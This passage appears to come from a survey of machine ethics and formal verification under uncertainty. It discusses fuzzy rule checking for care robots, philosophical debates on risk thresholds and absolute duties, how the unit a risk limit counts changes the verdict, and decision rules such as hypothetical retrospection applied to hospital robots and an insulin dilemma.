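Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check a set of fuzzy rules rather than what follows from a model of the world, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do. In their example, a patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot must decide whether to accept her decision, try again later or try again now. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10. It converts the severity rating into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and the mental condition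 rating into degrees of "bad", "average" and "good". It uses one group of rules to derive the risk of physical harm from these degrees and another to choose its action. For instance, if the risk is high, the robot tries again now.

To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi translate them into a Petri net, a diagram that tracks which statements each rule makes true. They search it for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy, and find none. They then validate the rules against a reference set meant to represent expert judgement. The comparison shows that the rules omit the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine, so they add this factor and a missing rule.

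They also compared some results with a reference. When "severity is high" was true to degree 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8, the reference required "risk is high" to be true to a degree above 0.7. Multiplying the smaller degree, 0.8, by the experts' confidence in the rule, 0.9, gives 0.72, so this case passed. A second case, in which the robot should have tried again later, reached only 0.64 and failed, so the rules still needed correction.

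The 0.72 is not the probability that a patient in this condition will come to harm, so a hospital cannot compare it with a limit such as P≤0.01. Two hospitals with the same accident rate could also get different figures because their experts define "high" differently. *ff4ERA* (2025) builds a broader score from the level of each ethical risk, the experts' certainty and the importance they give to that kind of risk. In a sensitivity analysis, the experts' weights and certainty figures influenced the scores most. The framework makes those judgements easy to inspect, but a precise score may still reflect the experts' opinions more than the patient's condition.

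*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) argues that degrees of possibility suit ethical rules better than probabilities do. In its example, a robot should not open the curtains while its user is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. The user scores each garment by how much it counts towards being dressed, with 1 for a sundress, 0.5 for trousers, 0.4 for a shirt and 0.1 for socks. She sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8, which a shirt and trousers together meet. In winter she is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but socks do not make her dressed, and a second pair adds nothing.

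The example shows that "dressed" is a matter of degree and that how common a garment is has no bearing on whether it covers someone. But the robot also has to recognise the garment. If its camera indicates a sundress with probability 0.9 and a towel with probability 0.1, the user's scores determine how dressed she would be in each case, but not whether a one-in-ten chance of exposing her is small enough for the robot to open the curtains.

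## How likely may the breach of a duty be before an act is forbidden?

A robot that might expose its user by opening the curtains raises a small version of a question that the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): how probable can the violation of a right be before it is wrong to run the risk? Nozick held that people have rights that others may not violate for the sake of a greater good, but almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk.

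The question is hardest for absolutists, who believe that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every obvious answer causes them trouble. If they forbid any act that has some chance of being of the wrong kind, someone with an absolute duty to keep promises could do almost nothing, because almost any act has a slight chance of breaking a forgotten promise. The rule "never bump a patient" had a similar effect on the hospital robot, which could obey it only by staying in the pharmacy. If absolutists instead forbid only acts that are certain to be wrong, they forbid hardly anything, because hardly anything is certain. A robot with a 0.999 chance of injuring a patient could then go ahead if the benefits were large enough.

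The principle of double effect, which stopped the smart home from evacuating its residents, might make a ban on any risk at all workable by limiting it to *intended* harm. A pilot who bombs a military target could then be sure of obeying the ban, even if he cannot be sure that no civilian will die. The limited ban should be easier to apply to machines, since a verifier can inspect a program's goals more easily than a pilot's. But Huemer points out that someone can intend a harm while being unsure whether the victim is innocent, as when a pilot fires at a person who may be a civilian. The pilot cannot excuse himself by saying that he aimed at the person and not at their innocence, because a pilot who bombs a city to terrify its government could say the same.

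The remaining option is to set a limit between zero and one on the probability of a breach. Good enough consequences can then justify an act only if that probability is no higher than this risk threshold. A PCTL formula such as P≤0.01 [F bump] sets such a limit if engineers treat it as a requirement that no amount of reward can override.

### Two skiers

The best-known argument against such limits is in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Assume that it is absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person, but not to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others. Nobody can tell whether the skier is doing this on purpose.

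Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the probability that the skier is innocent is 0.04. The limit then permits the shot, since it would save ten lives. On another slope, a second skier threatens ten other people and also has a 0.04 chance of being innocent, independently of the first. The limit permits that shot too. But the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

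which is above the limit. Shooting both skiers is therefore absolutely forbidden, although each shot on its own is permissible and the benefit has doubled along with the risk.

According to Huemer, who traces this kind of argument to a 1983 paper by Eric von Magnus, the limit violates the principle that if it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude cases where doing one act makes the other wrong. For example, a bomb disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both, so she may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. Shooting one skier has no such effect on the other.

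The same problem affects duties to bring something about. Suppose that helping to create a great work of art takes priority over any amount of ordinary charity if the chance of success is above some limit. Two artists each need $10,000 to continue working, and each has slightly less than the required chance of producing a masterpiece. A donor with $20,000 who considers each artist separately ought to give the money to the poor. But if the donor considers them as a pair, he ought to support both, because the chance that at least one of them will produce a masterpiece is above the limit.

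Many absolutists would permit killing the skier even if he were innocent, because he endangers others. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal trials, since it is much less controversial that punishing the innocent is wrong. A court can convict people only if it accepts less than certainty, but it will then eventually punish some who are innocent, and those who set it up know this in advance.

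Two risks add up to a larger one, which causes difficulty when a cut-off is combined with absolute priority. Saving ten lives is enough to justify one shot at a risk of 0.04, but saving a million would not justify two shots at a combined risk of 0.0784. The verdict then depends on whether someone describes the shootings as one act or two. A verifier faces a practical version of the same problem, because proving that each act stays within a limit does not prove that the whole plan does.

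The timing of the check makes this worse. Suppose a machine shoots the first skier and learns that he was guilty. Its chance of killing an innocent person from then on is only 0.04, so a check at that moment permits the second shot. A machine that checks only future risk will carry out, one act at a time, a plan that the same limit would have ruled out at the start.

### Counting the whole series

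One natural remedy is to apply the limit to everything the agent does in a series. Huemer attributes a view of roughly this kind to Patrick Hawley, who defended absolutism against Jackson and Smith in 2008. After the first shot, which carries a risk of 0.04, there is room for a second only if the chance that the second skier is innocent is at most

1 − 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.0104

At 0.04 the second shot is forbidden. This does not violate Huemer's principle, because whether the second shot was permissible depended on whether the first took place. Engineers could implement the idea by giving each robot an allowance of risk that its actions gradually use up.

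The remedy is reasonable for two shots but fails over a long series. Huemer imagines courts that convict people only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. If the limit is 0.05, the probability must be below 0.00005, a far stricter standard than any real court's. Even if every conviction carried an independent risk of only 0.00005, the probability of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass the limit at the 1,026th conviction. A large country would have to close its courts or raise the limit so far that it no longer protected anyone.

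It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If other people's acts count, each jury must be more certain than the last because of what earlier juries did. If only the agent's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. As Huemer notes, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it once convicted somebody with a 4% chance of being innocent. Similarly, a new hospital robot could make a trip that an identical but older robot would be forbidden to make.

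The hospital could renew each robot's allowance every month. But the robot would then be allowed to make a trip on the 1st that it was forbidden to make the day before, even though nothing about the patients had changed.

### A limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch gave another reply to Jackson and Smith, which Tenenbaum (2017) reports in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. They argue that duties of this kind are owed to particular people. Jane has a claim not to be killed and so does Barry, but there is no third person, Jane-or-Barry, who has a claim. The limit should therefore apply to the risk each individual faces. Neither skier has more than a 0.04 chance of being wrongly shot, so it is permissible to shoot both.

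This reply explains why criminal courts can be acceptable. They are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but any particular innocent person runs only a small risk. The reply also has a good moral basis, since people who object to being put at risk usually object to the risk they themselves face.

However, two acts may endanger the same person. If each carries an independent 0.04 risk to Jane, the original paradox arises again for her. Huemer allows that such cases are rarer than ones where the risks fall on different people, but they are not rare for the hospital robot, which passes the same beds several times a day.

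Huemer mainly objects that the limit can favour harming more people. He imagines a soldier, Joe, who is fighting a just war and has three ways to end it. Each would save many times more lives than it would take. The limit for each person is 10%.

| Tactic | Risk to the person most at risk | Expected innocent deaths | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
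| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

If Joe's only options are to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the limit requires him to destroy the city. He would then be certain to kill a million innocent people to avoid a 10.1% chance of killing one.

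Tenenbaum gives the example of a man who wants to drive to a shop for new running shoes. Officials warn him that driving will release a virus that will spread rapidly from person to person around the world. At any moment exactly one person on Earth is vulnerable to it, and within an hour it will almost certainly reach and kill someone. Each individual has only about a one in seven billion chance of being the victim, and a driver may surely impose that much risk on a passenger to buy shoes. But the man may not drive if doing so will almost certainly kill someone. Once the virus has killed, a particular victim has a complaint against the driver, who knew that there would be one.

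Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could add a limit on the total number of people harmed, which would deal with the cases of the virus and the cities. But this second limit would apply to acts taken together, so the puzzle about combining permissible acts would return. Limits for each person are best understood as protecting people from bearing too much of a risk, and they do not show that the total risk is acceptable.

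### Weighing the duty by the probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute duties. Suppose that the certainty of breaching a duty is a reason of weight W against an act. If the breach has only a probability p, the reason has weight

p × W

where W measures how much of some ordinary good it would take to outweigh the duty. Suppose it takes more than 100 lives saved to outweigh the killing of one innocent person. A 0.04 chance that a skier is innocent then has a weight of 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is less than the ten lives at stake, so the shot is permissible. For both skiers, the weight is 8 and there are 20 lives at stake. The pair is permissible for the same reason as each shot on its own.

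The sums work because this method uses the *expected number* of innocent deaths, 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, rather than the probability of at least one death, 0.0784. The probability is slightly lower because it counts the chance of two deaths only once. Expected numbers can be added however someone divides up the acts.

The method's drawback is clearest when p is 1, meaning that the skier is known to be innocent. The weight against shooting him is then 100, so an avalanche that threatened 101 people would justify shooting him. Raising W to a million makes such cases rarer, but for any finite W, some benefit is large enough to outweigh the duty. If small benefits can be added together, enough of them would outweigh it even if they saved no lives. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a moral theory cannot maximise expected value, treat the value of each benefit as independent of everything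 else, and still have duties that no benefit can outweigh.

Huemer finds this result acceptable. Rights can still matter enormously and give way only in extreme circumstances, and he doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over this moderate position. In a machine, though, how easily rights give way depends on the value someone chooses for W. A designer who sets it a little too low can authorise a breach in ordinary conditions, and a program that maximises expected value will reliably find the cases where this happens.

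Making W infinite would keep the duty absolute, but infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor who has three drugs that can cure a fatal disease. The first has a 0.2 chance of killing the patient, the second a 0.01 chance and the third a minute one. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected value, minus infinity, so the doctor may give the patient the most dangerous one.

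### Absolute priority under risk

Smith avoids infinity by scoring each outcome with two numbers. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The doctor compares options by the expected value of the first number and uses that of the second only to break ties. This ranks the three drugs in the right order. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because headaches affect only the second number.

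Lee-Stronach supports a similar rule, under which an agent first does what is right as far as possible and only then considers what is good. He shows that it avoids the problems with limits. The rule always permits the option with the lowest risk of wrongdoing, whereas a ban on all risk may permit nothing. It also ranks options that would all exceed a fixed limit. Suppose a fire closes the hospital robot's long route and the only ways left carry a 0.02 and a 0.05 chance of bumping a patient. A limit of 0.01 forbids both and does not favour the safer one. The next section discusses ways to handle such predicaments, including Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection.

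But a strict order makes tiny risks overwhelmingly important. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. The drive is worse on the first number, so it is forbidden, even if it would relieve a million headaches. Headaches count only when the risks are tied, which is rare when a computer calculates them to ten decimal places. A hospital robot that ranked avoiding bumps above making deliveries in this way would never leave the pharmacy, because every trip carries some risk of a bump.

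Smith therefore considers ignoring any risk below a very low limit, such as one in five million. The drive is then permissible. But whether a risk falls below the limit can depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. In another of his cases, one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is below the limit, so a person may ignore it and give a friend a pill. But the chance of picking any particular pill is also one in ten million. If the person lists the possible outcomes pill by pill, every outcome is below the limit, and there is nothing left to base a decision on.

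Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even very remote possibilities seriously damages an agent's ability to make rational decisions, partly because the results depend on how the possibilities are divided. Model checkers are especially prone to this problem. In a detailed model of a ward, every complete run may have a tiny probability, including the uneventful ones. A verifier who discarded each run below some probability threshold could therefore discard every accident, even if accidents were common overall.

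Smith proposes to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable. A fatal crash on a short, careful drive would be abnormal and would call for an explanation. Picking the poisoned pill would presumably be no more abnormal than picking any other, so that risk would not be negligible. This fits common sense quite well, but the probabilities in a Markov decision process contain no information about what is normal. Engineers would need to supply a separate ranking of outcomes by abnormality and defend it.

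*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolute priorities using orthodox expected utility theory. As Smith describes their strategy, each additional headache matters less than the one before, so the total badness of headaches approaches a ceiling without reaching it. If a death is worse than that ceiling, no number of headaches can outweigh it. But since the death is only finitely bad, a small enough risk of it can be worth running.

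Suppose the total value of relieving headaches can never reach 1, and a death has a value of −20. Then no number of headaches justifies a risk of death above 1/20, or 0.05. This risk threshold follows from the theory and doesn't have to be added separately. The theory also limits combinations of acts. Suppose each of two acts relieves a million headaches but carries a 0.04 risk of killing someone, an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. If relieving the first million has a value of 0.9, either act is permissible on its own. But relieving the second million adds less than 0.1, so someone who has performed one act should not perform the other. Hawley's view gives the same verdict, but this theory also provides a reason for it, which is that the second act does much less good.

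That reason is hard to justify, because the second million people are in just as much pain as the first. Smith objects that the approach values some people's wellbeing more than others'. Lee-Stronach answers that, for many philosophers since Kant, the moral worth of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve it. If someone tortures a child to make a city happy, the city's happiness counts for little or nothing in favour of the act. This plausibly explains why benefits lose value when they come from wrongdoing. It explains less well why one patient's relief should count for less because another patient has already had some.

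### Acts that differ in kind

Tenenbaum thinks that duties should not be multiplied by probabilities, though he agrees that risk matters. In one of his examples, a driver taking food to famine victims could save several days by crossing farmland where children play, but his truck is too high for him to see them. He must not cross in July, when the children are on holiday. He ought to cross in September, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away from the harvest. But this does not show that wrongness shrinks in proportion to the risk. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a statement with a one-in-ten chance of being a lie is not obviously one-tenth as disrespectful.

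Tenenbaum argues that moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and that risk affects which kind of act someone is performing. For example, a set of rules might forbid killing, allow people to endanger a life only for the sake of a very significant good, and let them impose trivial risks for small benefits. These kinds do not correspond neatly to ranges of probability. Tenenbaum says he shoots so badly that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a person he fired at from ten metres away. In the morally important sense, though, he endangers only the person he fires at.

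Knowledge also affects which acts are available. A host who ought not to serve meat to vegetarians has to find out whether a guest is vegetarian. Learning that she grew up in Texas is not enough, even if it makes it likely that she eats meat. A man who has forgotten what he promised his wife cannot keep the promise by buying yogurt just because that is most likely what he promised. Similarly, someone may shoot an attacker they *know* to be guilty. If they know that both skiers are guilty, they may shoot both without adding up any probabilities.

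How much evidence someone needs in order to know something may depend on what is at stake. Tenenbaum imagines owning a llama, Larry, that children pay to pet. He knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he can let a nervous child come near. If he then hears that the child has an allergy and that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life, it no longer seems right to say that he knows Larry won't spit, even though his evidence about Larry hasn't changed.

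Long series of acts still cause difficulties. A soldier might know, each time he shoots, that his target is an enemy fighter, and also know that he will probably kill a civilian by mistake before a long war is over. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. He regards this as a strength of his view, because a series that someone knowingly undertakes is itself a further act.

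He gives the example of an office worker who brings his dog to work. One of his colleagues, he doesn't know which, would have a serious allergic reaction if she were trapped in a broken-down lift with the dog. The chance of this on any one ride is tiny, so he may take the dog up to his desk. Then he gets a job operating the lift. Each ride is as safe as before, but he should now leave the dog at home, because riding with it all day creates a significant risk. He could call it a tragic coincidence if his colleague fell ill after one of his occasional rides, but not if it happened while he was the lift operator.

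People reason like this about their own safety. If a bicycle ride has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a serious accident, it makes sense to cycle to a concert. Someone who cycles to and from work for ten years makes about 5,000 trips and has nearly a 5% chance of such an accident. They might sensibly decide not to commute by bicycle but still ride occasionally. Standard expected utility theory cannot justify this combination if the rides are independent and equally useful, because every ride then has the same expected utility.

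Tenenbaum's view also explains why splitting a dangerous act into several less risky ones does not make it acceptable. Suppose every bullet fired hits its target. Firing once at someone with a six-shot revolver that holds four bullets has a 0.667 chance of hitting them, and firing once with each of six revolvers that hold one bullet each has a 0.665 chance. Each shot in the second method is unlikely to do harm, but nobody would think that makes the method permissible.

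This view is harder to use in verification than a limit. Tenenbaum deliberately leaves the boundary between a trivial risk and endangering someone vague, but a model checker needs a number. Engineers could choose one as an approximation, but the same number is unlikely to work for both driving and shooting. A machine that acts on probabilities would also need a way to decide when it knows something. If its designers said that it knows whatever it believes with probability 0.99, they would reintroduce a limit and, with it, the paradox of the two skiers.

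### What the limit counts

Any bound that a model checker proves applies to one run of a model, and the modeller decides where a run ends. The safest policy for the drone in high wind had a 0.998 chance of avoiding the playground, but that figure covers a single flight. If flights are independent, the chance that all n flights avoid it is 0.998ⁿ. This is about 0.82 for 100 flights, falls below one half at 347 and is about 0.14 for 1,000.

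If the model runs for longer, the property must also state a period, such as a shift or the robot's working life. If the hospital robot in the model returns to the pharmacy after every delivery, forever, and each trip has the same small chance of a bump, then the probability of *eventually* bumping a patient is exactly 1. The robot would then fail any limit below 1, however small the chance per trip.

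The choice of unit can change whether an act is forbidden. The table applies a limit of 0.01 to the robot's long route, on which each trip has a 0.001 chance of a bump. It assumes that trips are independent, that each of the ward's 40 patients is equally likely to be bumped, and that the fleet has five robots on separate wards.

| Unit | Calculation | Probability | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
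| One act: a single trip | given | 0.001 | Yes |
| One mission: a shift of 10 trips | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 0.00996 | Yes |
| One person: a patient there for 1,000 trips | 1 − (1 − 0.001/40)¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.025 | No |
| One fleet: five robots making 1,000 trips each | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.993 | No |

A limit per act is the easiest to check but also the easiest to evade, because nothing fixes how much of a machine's behaviour counts as one act. The robot's short route has a 0.02 chance of a bump, which exceeds the limit. If the modeller divides the corridor into 20 equal stretches and counts each as a separate act, each has a risk of about 0.001, and the robot is allowed to take the whole route. A shield that checked only the immediate risk of each step would also allow it.

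A mission is less arbitrary if it corresponds to something people recognise, like a shift or the delivery of a heart. Where it begins and ends still affects whether the hospital complies with the limit. An eleventh trip would raise the risk for the shift to 0.0109 and exceed the limit, but a hospital that switched to shorter shifts could make more trips per day and still comply.

A limit per person is meant to protect people who are exposed repeatedly, such as long-stay patients, whose risk can build up unnoticed under a limit per trip or per shift. The calculation in the table is too simple for this purpose because it averages over the ward. The limit should cover the risk to a patient whose bed is beside the lift, which may be several times the average. To enforce it, the hospital would have to track each person's exposure. Even then, as in the virus example, the hospital can keep within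 the limit by spreading a large total risk over many people.

A fleet limit controls the total risk but is very demanding. To keep the chance of any bump below 0.01 over 5,000 trips, each trip would need a risk of about two in a million, 500 times lower than the long route's. A small clinic with one robot could meet the limit with a machine that a large hospital would have to withdraw, although patients would be equally safe beside it in either place. Huemer raised the same difficulty about juries. A company could also lower the risk per fleet by splitting one fleet into several.

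The fleet figures also depend heavily on the drones failing independently, which is doubtful for machines that run the same software. Suppose that all 347 drones fly once on the same day and share a fault that a certain gust of wind would trigger, so that, in the extreme case, either every drone enters the playground or none does. The chance of at least one breach is then only 0.002, compared with about one half for independent drones, but a breach would put 347 drones over the playground at once. The expected number of drones entering the playground is about 0.69 in both cases. A limit on the chance of *any* breach therefore favours the fleet that fails all together, much as Joe's limit favoured bombing the building. To tell the two fleets apart, a regulator would need something like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which gives the probability of each level of damage.

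A verifier who doubts that failures are independent can add up the risks of the separate trips. The chance of at least one breach is never greater than this sum, however the failures are linked. Ten trips that each carry a 0.001 risk of a bump therefore have at most a 0.01 chance of any bump. Over 5,000 trips the sum is 5. This is the expected number of bumps, but it is useless as a bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1.

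The units are compatible because the robot and the hospital make different decisions. The robot chooses a route, so a limit per trip suits it. The hospital chooses to make 5,000 trips, and on Tenenbaum's account that is a separate act, like accepting the job in the lift. The hospital can therefore require the robot to stay within 0.01 on each trip and limit the risk any one patient may face during a stay, but it must still justify about five bumps in total. If it cannot, it must make fewer trips or buy a safer robot. If it decides that the deliveries are worth five bumps, it is weighing the duty against the benefits and should not describe the duty as absolute.

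## How should a machine choose when every option may turn out badly?

A risk limit can rule out options, but a machine needs another way to choose when every option exceeds the limit, as happened when a fire closed the hospital robot's long route.

A case about insulin has become a standard test for such choices. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his supply through no fault of his own and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turned the case into a Markov decision process. Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and in each hour that he waits he has a 0.6 chance of dying. If he steals Carla's insulin, there are four possible results:

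- both live (probability 0.6)
- only Hal dies, because the insulin is not enough (0.15)
- only Carla dies, because she needed it (0.15)
- both die (0.1)

Each death has a value of −10. Stealing now has an expected utility of 0.3 × −10 + 0.1 × −20 = −5. If Hal waits an hour and steals only if he is still alive, it is 0.6 × −10 + 0.4 × −5 = −8. If he waits both hours, he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so it is 0.84 × −10 = −8.4.

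### Four rules for the same choice

Engineers could give a machine in Hal's position any of several decision rules and use a verifier to prove that the machine follows the chosen rule. The table gives the figures needed to apply four common rules.

| Policy | Expected utility | Worst outcome | Average of the worst 10% | Probability of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | −5 | −20 | −20 | 1 |
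| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | −20 | −14 | 0.4 |
| Wait both hours | −8.4 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Most machine ethics programs that deal with chance at all maximise expected utility. For a policy π with possible outcomes o, that is

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o)

Under this rule, Hal should steal now. The rule accounts for every probability and value, but somebody has to put all the outcomes on one scale. Kolker and colleagues imagine a designer who scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100. The machine would then treat ten injuries as equal to one death, which few people would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that the rule may give implausible weight to tiny chances of astronomically good or bad outcomes.

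A more cautious designer could have the machine pick the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It maximises

min u(o), over all outcomes o with P(o | π) > 0

This rule can be applied without knowing how likely each outcome is. That makes it attractive for decisions "under uncertainty", which traditionally means that the probabilities are unknown, whereas they are known in decisions "under risk", as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Uncertainty and Control*. The rule favours waiting both hours, because stealing could kill two people and waiting can kill only one. But it would still favour waiting, which leaves Hal with an 84% chance of dying, if stealing had a one in a million chance of killing both and otherwise saved both.

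Conditional value at risk, a measure widely used in finance, lies between these two rules. It is the average value of the worst outcomes, up to a total probability α:

CVaR(π) = (1/α) × Σ qᵢ × u(oᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the amount of outcome i's probability that counts toward the average. We count from the worst outcome upward until the total reaches α. If Hal waits an hour and then steals, there is a 0.04 chance that both will die. With α = 0.1, all of that counts, and the remaining 0.06 comes from the probability that only one dies, so the average is (0.04 × −20 + 0.06 × −10) / 0.1 = −14.

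Engineers could set a limit on this figure and maximise expected utility within it. If the limit were −15, stealing now would break it, at −20. Of the two remaining policies, waiting an hour and then stealing has the higher expected utility, so the machine would choose that. Hal would probably die during the hour and, if he survived, would still steal. The delay meets the limit only because Hal will often die before he can endanger Carla.

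The fourth rule puts duties in a strict order. If Bₖ(π) is the probability of breaching duty k, then π is better than another policy π′ when

Bₖ(π) < Bₖ(π′), for the first duty k on which they differ

If "do not steal" ranks highest, Hal waits both hours. The uncrewed aircraft's principles were ranked in a similar way, but without the probabilities. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of where strict priority goes wrong. In it, a holiday in Hawaii ranks above any number of apples, which seems reasonable when someone has to choose between one apple and a coin toss for the holiday. But the same ranking implies that a person should give up a free apple every day for life in return for a minute chance of the holiday.

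### Looking back from each outcome

Hansson offered another approach in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). The decision-maker imagines that one of the possible developments has already happened, looks back, and asks whether the decision was acceptable, judging it by their present values and the information they had when they made it. They then do the same for the other possible developments, and choose an option that is acceptable from all these viewpoints.

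Nobody can imagine every consequence of a decision, so Hansson recommends looking for the probable developments that would be hardest to defend morally. As Kolker and colleagues describe the method, each development should extend far enough to include everything morally relevant and, as far as possible, contain the same kinds of information as the others. The judgements are always comparative, because choosing A means choosing it over B.

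Hansson illustrates the method with the apple and the coin. A person who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can defend the decision because they had a good chance of something much better. A person who takes the apple has to admit that they passed up that chance. Tossing the coin is therefore the option they can defend however it turns out.

Hansson calls this "negative retrospection", which means finding a flaw in the decision itself. He avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have foreseen, though "justified regret" is close in meaning. The method disregards the kind of bad luck that separated Nagel's two negligent drivers. Rescuers who block neither shaft and lose one miner have no justified regret, because the alternative was to risk ten lives.

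### Arguments and attacks

Kolker and colleagues turned the method into a program. For each possible outcome of each action, the program produces an argument that it was acceptable to take that action, even though it led to that outcome with that probability. Every argument stands unless an argument for a different action defeats it, which they call an attack. Suppose action A led to outcome a, and action B led to outcome b. The argument from a attacks the argument from b if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

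1. Did b violate a moral principle that a did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to violate that principle?

For a utilitarian theory, the questions become whether a was better than b and whether A had the higher expected utility. A yes to the first means that things could have gone better, and a yes to the second means that the person deciding could have known it.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with a company that can either make a beauty product, which is certain to succeed, or research a drug that has a 0.5 chance of saving lives. There are three arguments, based on the beauty product, the successful drug and the failed research. The argument from the successful drug attacks the one from the beauty product, because saving lives is better and research had the better prospects. The argument from the beauty product does not attack the one from the failed research because, although a beauty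 product is better than nothing, making one did not have the better prospects. The company can therefore defend the research whether or not it succeeds. Under the worst-case rule, the company would have chosen the beauty product.

A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability that it leads to an outcome whose argument is under attack, and the program selects the policy with the lowest value. In the example, the value is 0 for the research and 1 for the beauty product.

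Maximising expected utility also favours the research. The two methods always agree when the procedure uses a single utilitarian theory of the simple kind that Kolker and colleagues used in 2025. The policy with the highest expected utility can never be attacked, because the answer to the second question is always no. Any policy with a lower expected utility is always attacked, because at least one of its outcomes is worse than one of the best policy's outcomes. The procedure therefore makes the same questionable trade between injuries and deaths, although it also gives reasons that a person can inspect. It can make different choices from expected utility only when it considers more than one theory.

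Suppose the robot in the fire has two equally ranked duties, to deliver medicine and to avoid bumping patients. It can stay in the pharmacy or take one of two open routes. Staying is certain to breach the duty to deliver, so its non-acceptability is 1. The robot would deliver the medicine by either route, but one has a 0.02 chance of bumping someone and the other a 0.05 chance, and each route's non-acceptability equals that chance. The robot takes the safer route, although a limit of 0.01 would have forbidden it.

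Kolker and colleagues tested the 2023 program on an imaginary university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library's computer can identify from other students' loans which book would help. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student will use it. The student has a 0.7 chance of passing with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. But the recommendation uses those other students' data without their consent, and there is a 0.05 chance that they will find out.

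The program recommends the book if only the student's result matters, or if a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1. If discovery is worth −5, the program ignores the book, because the expected utility of recommending it is 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29, against 0.30 for ignoring it. At −4, it would still recommend the book. When Kolker and colleagues added a duty not to misuse data, every argument for recommending the book came under attack, and the program chose to ignore the book even though the student would probably fail.

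### Adding a duty not to steal

The 2025 paper extends the method from single actions to policies, so it can compare Hal's three plans. If utility is the only theory, Hal steals now. Kolker and colleagues then add an absolute duty not to steal, under which any chance of theft counts as a violation.

With two theories, non-acceptability is a sum. It adds the probability of an outcome that is open to attack on grounds of utility to the probability of one that is open to attack on grounds of duty. If the theories have equal rank, the figures are:

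| Policy | Attacks from utility | Attacks from duty | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Wait both hours | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

The paper gives the totals for stealing now and for waiting both hours, and the middle row comes from the same method. Hal can regret waiting only if he dies, which has a probability of 0.84. If he steals now, he breaks the duty whatever happens next. The program therefore has him wait, although waiting has the lowest expected utility of the three policies. The total can exceed 1, as it does at 1.16, so it is no longer a probability.

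Stakeholders can also rank one theory above another. An attack then fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack. Hal steals now if utility ranks first, because the duty's attack on stealing fails, and waits if the duty ranks first, because utility's attack on waiting fails. The chosen policy has a non-acceptability of 0 in both cases.

In this case, ranking the duty and utility equally gives the same result as putting the duty first. Suppose that stealing were certain to save Hal and could not hurt Carla. The duty would still attack every outcome of stealing, for a total probability of 1, while utility would still attack waiting with a probability of only 0.84, so Hal would have to wait. Changing the value of his death from −10 to −1,000,000 would make no difference, because the critical questions depend only on which outcome is better, not on how much better it is.

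The hospital robot would have a similar problem. If avoiding bumps and avoiding late deliveries rank equally, the short route has a non-acceptability of 0.02, from bumps, and the long route has 0.10, from late deliveries. The robot would choose the short route, as though bumping a patient were no worse than bringing the medicine late. If avoiding bumps ranked first, it would take the long route. Non-acceptability measures how likely a justified regret is, not how serious it would be, so only the ranking can distinguish grave wrongs from minor ones.

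### Testing the planner

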